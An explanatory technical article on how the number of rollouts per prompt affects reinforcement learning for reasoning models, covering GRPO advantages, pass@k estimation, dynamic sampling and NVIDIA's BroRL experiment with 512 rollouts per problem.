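# Scaling Rollouts per Prompt to Find Rare Solutions in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning

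## How reasoning models learn from groups of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make right attempts more probable. Mathematics and programming suit the method best because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. RLVR is the main technique behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

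The algorithm can reinforce a right answer only if the model produces one, so learning from a hard problem depends partly on luck. Right answers may appear only once in fifty attempts, or once in a thousand, and most training runs draw between eight and sixty-four attempts at each problem. Some researchers have tried drawing hundreds instead, and others have changed what they reward. Both approaches are relevant to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve.

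A prompt is a training problem, and a rollout is one complete answer to it, including the reasoning. The group size, N, is the number of rollouts the model produces for one prompt in one training step. Each prompt has a success probability, p, which is the chance that a single rollout is correct and which changes as the model learns. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

### One training step

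The usual RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A GRPO run repeats the same cycle hundreds of times.

At the start of each cycle, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model answers each one N times. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a set of weighted options, so the N rollouts contain different steps and often end in different answers.

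*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 if it is not. DeepSeek's original experiments scored rollouts with a trained reward model, whereas RLVR uses a fixed program instead. Training aims to maximise the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this equals p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, averaged over the training prompts.

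The rewards alone do not tell the algorithm how strongly to react. A correct answer to an easy problem is no news, while a correct answer to a hard one is worth a lot. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, handled this by training a second network to predict how well an attempt would turn out. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage, the number that weights its contribution to the update:

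advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages add up to zero.

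If seven of the eight rollouts had been correct, each correct one would have scored only +0.38. The group mean thus adjusts for difficulty without anyone labeling the problems as easy or hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the same point.

Some software divides by N − 1 rather than N when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this difference, along with the small constant that implementers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

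That constant matters when all the rollouts get the same reward. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right. Many developers therefore discard such groups, a practice called dynamic sampling. The training runs in *Olmo 3* (2025) remove them, and those in *ZGCM-1* (2026) also replace them with new ones. Dynamic sampling keeps the batch full of usable comparisons, but it wastes the computing time used to generate the discarded rollouts.

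In the last part of the cycle, GRPO updates the model. It assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in that rollout, so a useful step and a useless one in the same rollout both get +1.73. It then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of correct rollouts more probable and those of wrong rollouts less probable. A clip limits how far one batch can move the probability of any token. DeepSeek's version also included a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Some recent runs leave this penalty out, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). After the update, the trainer copies the new parameters to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next batch begins.

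Training accuracy can rise quickly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of a model with about four billion parameters rose from 7% at the first step to 41% at step 50, then levelled off a little above 50% after about 150 steps.

Some developers subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the division is the only step in the advantage formula that changes what the training maximises. Subtracting the group mean gives the same result as comparing each rollout with the average of the other N − 1, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts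 on which nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, because their standard deviation is small. *GLM-5* (2026) uses both forms, dividing by the standard deviation for reasoning problems and subtracting only the mean for longer agentic tasks, such as software engineering.

### pass@1, pass@k and coverage

To evaluate such training, researchers have the trained model attempt each test problem many times. They then calculate pass@1, the average chance that a single rollout is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves in 2% of its attempts therefore has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@16 of 28% and a pass@256 of 99%.

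Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other, while model B solves each 25% of the time. A has the higher pass@1, at 45% compared with 25% for B, but its pass@k cannot exceed 50% because it can solve only one of the problems. B has the higher pass@k by k = 3 and reaches 99% at k = 16. A model's score at large k therefore depends mostly on how many problems it can solve at all, while its score at k = 1 depends mostly on how reliably it solves them.

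Nobody can observe p directly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. If a model produces n samples for a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate, which goes back to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues in 2021, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and n is the number of test samples, which is unrelated to the group size N. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 16 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, there are 1,820 ways to pick four samples, and 1,001 of those include neither correct answer. The estimate is therefore 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 45%.

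*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the formula is unbiased, or right on average over repeated experiments. Any k of the n samples form a valid trial of pass@k, and the formula averages over all such trials. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. An unbiased estimate of pass@256 therefore needs at least 256 samples per problem, which is one reason evaluations at large k require a lot of compute.

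A common shortcut is to put the observed success rate c/n into the formula for a single prompt and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. *CARM* (2026) does this with 16 samples per problem and labels the result as a statistic for drawing with replacement. The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. In the example above, it gives 41% instead of 45%, and the gap widens as k approaches n. For one correct answer in 16 samples and k = 16, the standard estimate is 100% and the shortcut gives 64%. Pass@k figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers computed them in the same way.

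Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of samples. When k equals n, the standard formula gives 1 for a problem with at least one correct sample and 0 otherwise, so its average over the test set is the coverage at n samples.

### The suspicion that training only sharpens

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already raised doubts about what this kind of training adds. In one comparison, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy by majority vote (taking the most frequent of several answers) but not its pass@k. The DeepSeek researchers suspected that the training had made good answers more dependable without adding to the model's underlying abilities. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared a range of RLVR-trained models with their base models. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached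 the tens or hundreds. Model A and model B above differ in this way. The finding raised the suspicion that RLVR only sharpens a model, meaning that it makes the model more reliably produce answers it already finds sometimes, and may even make it lose some rare ones.

If this happens under the usual settings, the settings may be the cause. *BroRL* (2025) uses far more rollouts per prompt than usual, so each update draws on a much fuller sample of what the model can produce. Walder and Karkhanis instead change the reward so that training maximises the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct, rather than each rollout's individual chance of being correct.

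Some evidence suggests that rare successes are a bottleneck. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems within 64 samples, and the share was still rising. According to the study, when a model succeeds on a few percent of attempts, a group of sixteen samples contains a correct answer less than half the time.

### How many rollouts developers use

Bay and Yearick remark that group sizes of 8 and 16 come more from convention than from calculation. DeepSeek's 2024 experiments used groups of 64. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 32 for reasoning problems, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large open model from NVIDIA, reports 16. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which cover smaller models in the same family, also report 16, as does *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a Nemotron model to write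 olympiad proofs. The table lists the runs for which the number of prompts per step is also clear.

| Training run | Rollouts per prompt (N) | Prompts per step | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, tool use | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| *ZGCM-1*, smaller setting | 16 | 24 | 384 |
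| *ZGCM-1*, larger setting | 8 | 384 | 3,072 |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |

The larger of the two settings in *ZGCM-1* uses eight times as many rollouts as the smaller, but spreads them over more problems, with half as many attempts at each.

The choice of training problems can also limit learning from rare answers. For the olympiad model, the developers kept only problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. A problem with a 2% success probability has about an 8% chance of passing that filter, so the filter removes most such problems. The *GLM-5* team instead looked for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

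Rollouts take a lot of compute. The olympiad run allowed sequences of up to 131,072 tokens and used 128 compute nodes to generate them, as many as it used for the updates. The experiments with large groups set N to 512, so each problem got as many rollouts as the Nemotron 3.5 Bolt tool-use run generated for all 32 problems in a step.

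## Why small groups miss rare correct answers, and what one success does to the update

A single rollout fails with probability 1 − p. The model samples the N rollouts in a group independently, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the group contains at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability that a group contains at least one correct answer follows the pass@k formula, with the training group size as k. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

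| Success probability (p) | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 5.0% |

Doubling the group nearly doubles the chance of a success while N × p is far below 1, but the gains shrink after that. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.7/p rollouts and a 95% chance takes about 3/p, or roughly 700 and 3,000 rollouts at p = 0.1%. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses the same formula to argue against giving every prompt the same group size, because a small group almost always includes a success on easy prompts but rarely includes one on prompts the model can barely solve.

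A problem can therefore count as solved in an evaluation and still give the training nothing to learn from. At p = 1%, a group of 8 misses the correct answer 92% of the time, although pass@256 on the same problem is also 92%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) expresses this mismatch as a formula, in which a problem whose pass@256 is q has probability (1 − q)^(8/256) of producing no success in eight rollouts. That probability is 93.1% when pass@256 is 90%, and still 80.6% when it is 99.9%. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of the model's reach. Failures across a larger group are stronger evidence, because a solvable problem is less likely to produce them. For a problem with p = 5%, the chance of seeing only failures falls from 66% with 8 rollouts to 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

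### The same number of rollouts finds the same number of answers

If the probability p that a rollout is correct stays fixed, large groups don't find more rare answers for the compute they use. A group of N rollouts contains N × p correct answers on average, or p per rollout. Visiting a problem 32 times with 16 rollouts each takes 512 rollouts, the same as visiting it once with 512. At p = 0.1%, either schedule finds 0.51 correct answers on average and has a 40% chance of finding at least one.

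Suppose a trainer has 128 problems and can generate 2,048 rollouts per step. With N = 16, each step covers all 128 problems. With N = 512, each step covers only four, so the trainer needs 32 steps to cover all 128. After 32 steps, each problem has received 512 rollouts under both schedules.

Any advantage of large groups must therefore come from something other than the number of draws, possibly their timing. Under the first schedule, the trainer updates the model 31 times between a problem's first and last visit, and each update also depends on the other 127 problems. Some of those updates may lower the problem's success probability p, an effect known as prompt interference. If p fell from 0.1% to 0.05% halfway through, the 32 visits would yield 0.38 correct answers on average instead of 0.51. A single visit with 512 rollouts takes all its samples before any such decline.

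Timing can also favour small groups. Training on other problems may raise p, and a success on an early visit makes success more likely on later ones. With one large group, all 512 rollouts come from a model that has not yet learned from any of them. Which schedule finds more correct answers depends on whether p tends to rise or fall between visits, which the discovery formula does not predict.

Larger groups also give a less noisy estimate of the model's success rate on a prompt, which makes the update for that prompt steadier. At p = 5%, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points with 16 rollouts and 1.0 point with 512. But in the example above, using 512 rollouts per prompt reduces the batch from 128 prompts to four, so the overall direction of the update depends much more on which prompts the trainer draws. Large groups clearly reduce the noise in the whole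 update only when the trainer adds rollouts without removing prompts.

Experiments with ordinary group sizes are consistent with this explanation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts on models with seven billion parameters. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct training samples, but they used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. At equal compute, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups did better at high ones.

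The effect of group size also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports nine GRPO runs, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 on easy, medium and hard problems. Average accuracy rose slightly with group size at every difficulty level. Pass@256 fell with group size when the training problems were easy and rose when they were hard. The researchers' explanation is that further successes on an easy problem do not increase coverage. The larger groups also used more rollouts in total, so the runs do not separate the effect of group size from that of extra sampling.

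### How much one success counts

Suppose exactly one rollout in a group of N is correct. The mean reward is 1/N and the standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. Under GRPO, the advantage of the correct rollout is

(1 − 1/N) / (√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

which is 3.9 at N = 16 and 22.6 at N = 512. Each wrong rollout has an advantage of −1/√(N − 1), or −0.26 and −0.04.

A single success has a larger advantage in a larger group, but the prompt does not get a larger update because GRPO averages over the N rollouts. This multiplies the success's contribution by 1/N, so its weight is √(N − 1)/N, which is 0.24 at N = 16 and 0.044 at N = 512.

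Bay and Yearick prove a general version of this result. For each rollout, there is a direction in which moving the model's parameters makes that rollout more probable. GRPO's update for a prompt is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the wrong ones, multiplied by a weight equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When k of the N rollouts are correct, the weight is √(k(N − k))/N. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts are correct, and zero when all of them get the same reward.

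Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so a lone success has an advantage of only 1 − 1/N and a weight of (N − 1)/N² in the prompt's update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this shrinks the advantage nearly threefold at N = 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. At N = 512 the factor is about 23. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the updates unstable, which is the argument for omitting the division.

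| One correct rollout in the group | N = 16 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage under GRPO | 3.9 | 22.6 |
| Weight in the prompt's update under GRPO | 0.24 | 0.044 |
| The same, relative to an evenly split group | 48% | 8.8% |
| Advantage without the division | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Weight in the prompt's update without the division | 0.059 | 0.0020 |
| The same, relative to an evenly split group | 23% | 0.8% |

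The training runs in *BroRL* subtract the group mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That divisor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the prompts' relative weights, and the advantage of 22.6 does not apply.

All these weights are for one prompt. If the trainer keeps the total number of rollouts per step constant, raising N from 16 to 512 cuts the number of prompts per batch by a factor of 32, so each prompt has 32 times the share of the update. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of 512 then counts 5.8 times as much in the whole update as one in a group of 16. If the trainer keeps the number of prompts constant instead, the success in the larger group counts less than a fifth as much.

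A larger group is more likely to contain a success but gives a lone success less weight, so the prompt gets more frequent, smaller updates. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these two effects almost exactly cancel. At p = 0.1%, the average weight per visit, including visits that find no success, is 0.00094 with 16 rollouts and 0.00100 with 512.

Under GRPO the effects do not cancel. The average weight at p = 0.1% rises from 0.0039 to 0.0196, about fivefold, while the weight of a problem with p = 50% barely changes. Larger groups therefore shift GRPO's weight towards hard prompts, apart from how many correct answers they find. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the weight an unlimited group would give takes 11 rollouts for a problem with p = 50% and 69 for one with p = 5%. By their formula, at p = 0.1% a group of 16 gives 12% of the full weight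 and a group of 512 gives 62%.

The shortfall arises because a small group has too few rollouts to show how rare a success is. If computed from the exact success rate p, a correct rollout's advantage would be √((1 − p)/p), which is 9.9 at p = 1%. In a group of 16, the advantage cannot exceed 3.9. In a group of 512 with five correct rollouts, about the expected number, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 10.1. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the group at 16 and increases the advantage of these rare answers directly.

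### Dynamic sampling and groups without a success

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, even though a group of failures could in principle show the model what to avoid. If each of N rollouts independently has probability p of being correct, the probability that they are all correct or all incorrect is p^N + (1 − p)^N. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to measured success rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

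Dynamic sampling comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They were mainly concerned with prompts that had become too easy. As the model improved, it answered more prompts correctly on every attempt, which left fewer usable prompts in each batch and made the updates noisier. Their algorithm therefore keeps sampling new prompts until usable groups fill the batch.

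DAPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and batches of 512 prompts. Adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, 30 problems) from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes added one after another, so this result does not show how much it would help alone. The paper argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the longest rollouts usually determine generation time. In its test, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner.

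Discarding groups in which every rollout failed changes the mix of problems in the batch, though it loses no correct answers. With 16 rollouts, a problem with p = 1% passes the filter 15% of the time, while a problem with p = 50% almost always passes. When the trainer refills the batch, most of the replacements are therefore problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for this reason and gives harder prompts more rollouts instead.

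Larger groups weaken the filter's bias toward problems of medium difficulty. At N = 512, the problem with p = 1% passes the filter 99.4% of the time, but one with p = 0.1% still fails to pass 60% of the time. In *BroRL*, 62% of samples passed the filter with groups of 512, compared with 41% for groups of 16. Other methods change the rewards or the training data so that the model can learn from groups with no successes.

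### Hard problems that suddenly turn solvable

During training, a model may fail a hard problem for many steps and then suddenly start solving it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, investigate whether the failures before such a jump differ from failures on problems that stay unsolved. They track the time to first positive, which is the first training step at which the model solves a problem. They also count the problems that go from no correct rollouts to at least one, and those that go the other way.

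The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on the same 1,024 problems for ten consecutive steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. They then went back to the step with the most jumps and continued training from there twice, with the same model, data order and settings. Only the random sampling of rollouts differed. To score the two versions, they drew 64 rollouts per problem.

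Averaged over three runs, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved in the better version, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other version, the counts were 118 and 103. The mean time to first positive was almost identical, at 1.21 and 1.23 steps. On Math-Beyond, which tests whether training takes a model beyond its base, 12 of 134 unsolved problems became solved in the better version and about 8 in the other.

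Sampling noise alone could explain many of these jumps. A model with a 1.1% chance of solving a problem on each rollout has an even chance of solving it at least once in 64 rollouts. In two separate evaluations of the same model, the problem would go from unsolved to solved a quarter of the time and from solved to unsolved just as often. Such noise would produce counts as close as 120 and 116, but so would real gains and losses of similar size.

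Small groups also partly explain the suddenness. With eight rollouts per visit, a problem with a constant p of 1% gets its first success on the 13th visit on average. It looks unsolvable until then, and its success rate then appears to jump. A gradual rise in p would look abrupt for the same reason.

When a model solves a problem it previously failed, the number of successes helps to separate real change from luck. Chen and colleagues consider a problem that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and that the trained model then solved at least once in another 256. If p had not changed, a single success among the 512 attempts would occur in the second set half the time, but five successes would all occur there only 3% of the time. On three benchmarks outside the training data, the base model had failed to solve 265 problems. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70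 of them at least once, but it solved 43 of those exactly once and only three at least five times.

Zhu and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They found that failed rollouts on problems that later became solvable had more of their uncertainty in the first fifth of the answer than failed rollouts on problems that did not. This pattern may simply identify problems that already had a higher success probability, since those are also the most likely to yield a success soon. In a test on coding problems with another model, a similar measure separated the two kinds of problem only weakly, scoring 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

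The researchers used the signal to give graded penalties to the rollouts in all-wrong groups. Compared with GRPO, this raised pass@256 from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 47% to 53% on AIME 2025, or three and two more problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, the method scored 38% to GRPO's 33% on AIME 2024, but 13% to GRPO's 20% on AIME 2025.

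## Training with 512 rollouts per problem

In October 2025, NVIDIA researchers and their university co-authors further trained a model that had stopped improving, using 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. Their paper, *BroRL*, presents a mathematical argument for large groups of rollouts, a simulation and a training experiment. It later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with a summary that describes the same experiment on a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA published results from a longer run separately.

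### The mass-balance theorem

The theorem in *BroRL* describes how one training update changes the probability of a correct answer. It treats an answer as a single token, so a problem becomes a list of tokens, some correct and the rest incorrect. The model draws N tokens and receives a reward for each, and one update then changes the score of every token on the list. The resulting change in the total probability of the correct tokens is

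change in Q₊ = (η/N) × [ (r₊ − S) Q₋ A + (S − r₋) Q₊ B + S (Q₊ U₋ − Q₋ U₊) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of all correct and all incorrect tokens. Q₊ is the problem's success probability.
- r₊ and r₋ are the rewards for a correct and an incorrect token, such as 1 and −1.
- A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens that the model drew.
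- U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the correct and incorrect tokens that it did not draw.
- S is r₊ times the total probability of the drawn correct tokens, plus r₋ times that of the drawn incorrect ones.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update.

The term with A comes from the correct tokens in the sample, whose scores the update raises. This term cannot be negative because S never exceeds r₊. The term with B comes from the incorrect tokens in the sample. They lose probability, and some of it passes to correct tokens, so this term cannot be negative either.

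The last term, which the paper calls unsampled coupling, can have either sign. When S is positive, the update lowers the scores of every token the model did not draw, which helps if those tokens are incorrect and hurts if they are correct. When S is negative, as it usually is on a hard problem with rewards of 1 and −1, the update raises those scores.

Training on a small group can therefore make the model worse even when the sampled answer is correct. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, with probabilities of 40% and 10%, and fifty incorrect ones with 1% each. The model samples only the 10% answer and receives a reward of 1. By the formula, the probability of that answer rises by 0.0098 times the learning rate, but the probability of the other correct answer falls by 0.0130 times the learning rate, so the total probability of answering correctly falls.

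### What large groups do for rare answers

A larger group leaves fewer tokens unsampled. As with rare correct answers, the chance of missing a token with probability p in all N draws is (1 − p)^N. A missed token adds p² to U₊ or U₋, so its expected contribution is

p² (1 − p)^N

Here p is the probability of a single token, not the probability of solving the problem. *BroRL* proves the result as a lemma and concludes that the unsampled term becomes negligible as N grows, leaving the two terms that cannot be negative. A large enough group should then make correct answers more probable overall.

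The required group size depends strongly on p. The last column of the table gives the share of a token's expected contribution that remains when N rises from 16 to 512.

| Token probability | Chance of missing it, N = 16 | Chance of missing it, N = 512 | Share of the contribution that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 60% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |

The larger group shrinks the contribution about 146-fold for a token with a probability of 1%, but barely changes it for one with a probability of 0.01%.

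Such a rare token barely weakens the guarantee, because p² is only one hundred-millionth. For the same reason, we can conclude little about rare answers from the guarantee. It concerns the total probability of all correct answers, which a rare answer hardly affects.

The total probability of correct answers can rise while a rare correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose a problem has one correct answer with probability 60%, another with 1%, and an incorrect one with 39%. The group is large enough to include all three, so the unsampled term is zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives a higher total for the correct answers, but the rare one's probability falls. The update changes each answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the common correct answer's score rises far more than the rare one's. Because probabilities must add up to 1, some of the common answer's gain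 comes from the rare one. A larger group would not prevent this, because every answer has already been sampled.

### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem covers a single update. During training, each update changes the probabilities the model uses to sample the next group of rollouts, and small drops in a rare answer's probability can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

The lemma also treats an answer as one token, while real rollouts contain thousands. If a model assigns 90% probability to each token of a 1,000-token answer, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Almost all possible rollouts therefore remain unsampled whether N is 16 or 512. The lemma is more plausible if each "token" stands for a family of similar solutions, but the proof does not show that an update would affect all members of a family alike.

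The model in the theorem has a separate score for each token. A language model computes its scores from shared parameters, so prompt interference can occur in real training but not in the theorem.

The proof also uses a simplified loss, a linear approximation without the clip that limits updates in practice. It uses raw rewards, whereas the training runs in *BroRL* subtract the group's mean reward. Subtracting the mean changes S, which determines the size of the unsampled term. If the mean reward is m, rewards of 1 and 0 become 1 − m and −m. S is then zero whenever correct tokens' share of the drawn tokens' total probability equals their share of the draws. In that case the unsampled term vanishes at any group size.

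### The simulation

The researchers relaxed some of these conditions in a simulation with 128,000 tokens, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, of which 10,000 were correct. They varied N from 4 to 51,200. When N was large enough, the probability mass of the correct tokens increased. Raising N further gave larger gains, but each increase added less.

The simulation suggests that a group can be useful without covering most of the possibilities, since even 51,200 draws can include at most 40% of the 128,000 tokens. But it doesn't show how many rollouts a real problem needs, because it models a choice among single tokens, while a real model's solutions differ in length, share steps and have very unequal probabilities.

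### Restarting a stalled model

The experiment began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. NVIDIA had already trained it for 3,000 steps with a recipe for very long reinforcement learning runs. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the recipe and argues that it expands what a model can solve. The training covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, according to *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B* (2025), NVIDIA's description of the released models.

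The model's progress had slowed by step 3,000. The researchers continued training from that checkpoint in two runs, on the same 64 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One run kept 16 rollouts per prompt and used 512 prompts per step. The other used 512 rollouts per prompt and 128 prompts per step. Both used dynamic sampling.

The researchers tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, four coding benchmarks and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that programs generate and check. The scores are pass@1 percentages, averaged over 16 samples per problem. The last row shows the scores after 419 steps and comes from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

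| Checkpoint | Rollouts generated | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| N = 16, 225 more steps | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| N = 16, 535 more steps | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| N = 512, 107 more steps | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| N = 512, 134 more steps | 14.1 million | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
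| N = 512, 191 more steps | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| N = 512, 419 more steps | | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The fairest comparison is between step 535 of the N = 16 run and step 107 of the N = 512 run, because the two runs had generated similar numbers of rollouts by then. The N = 512 run scored 0.60 points higher in mathematics, 0.57 higher in code and 1.26 higher in Reasoning Gym, and it had taken 36 fewer hours.

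At N = 16, the math score barely changed between steps 225 and 535, code improved slightly, and Reasoning Gym fell. Most of the Reasoning Gym decline came from algorithmic puzzles, which dropped from 58.2 to 55.6. The N = 512 run improved on all three averages at every checkpoint, but slowly. From step 191 to step 419, which took 220 hours on 64 GPUs, it gained 0.63 points in math, 0.31 in Reasoning Gym, and 2.44 in code.

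According to NVIDIA's model description, training with large groups improved the model more than the preceding 1,000 steps with small groups. The averages rose more with large groups in mathematics (1.97 points compared with 1.55) and code (4.64 compared with 0.57), but slightly less in Reasoning Gym (2.11 compared with 2.23).

On a few benchmarks, neither run improved consistently, and *BroRL* suggests that 512 rollouts may still be too few for some harder problems.

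### Why generation was faster

The run with N = 512 generated 72.4 rollouts per second, compared with 36.5 at N = 16. It was faster because a GPU must load the model's parameters from memory to generate the next token of an answer, and one load can serve all the answers in progress. With few answers in progress, the GPU's processors spend much of their time waiting for that data, so adding more answers lets it produce more tokens in nearly the same time.

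A second advantage of large groups is that the software can process the shared prompt once and reuse the stored result for all 512 rollouts. This saves relatively little computation when rollouts are long, because the prompt is then a small part of the text.

The N = 512 run generated rollouts about twice as fast as the N = 16 run, but its overall throughput was only 47% higher. Based on the totals in the table, the N = 16 run processed about 22 rollouts per second over its 134 hours, and the N = 512 run processed about 32 per second over its first 98 hours. If the reported generation speeds held throughout, generation took about 79 of those hours for N = 16 and 43 for N = 512. The remaining time, about 55 hours in each run, went to model updates and other work.

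Most of this hardware advantage comes from having many rollouts in progress, whether or not they share a prompt. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the batch on fixed hardware in two systems. With one rollout per prompt in the first system, four times as many rollouts took only 1.74 times as long to collect, so generation was 2.29 times as fast. With groups of eight in the second, going from 128 to 512 prompts per step made generation 1.36 times as fast.

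The gain shrinks as the hardware nears full use. In the second system, most of the gain came from the first doubling of the batch. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found a similar limit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four older NVIDIA A40 GPUs. Beyond a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts, so larger batches no longer reduced the time per rollout. Memory is another limit, because the GPU must store intermediate results for each unfinished answer, and these grow with the answer's length.

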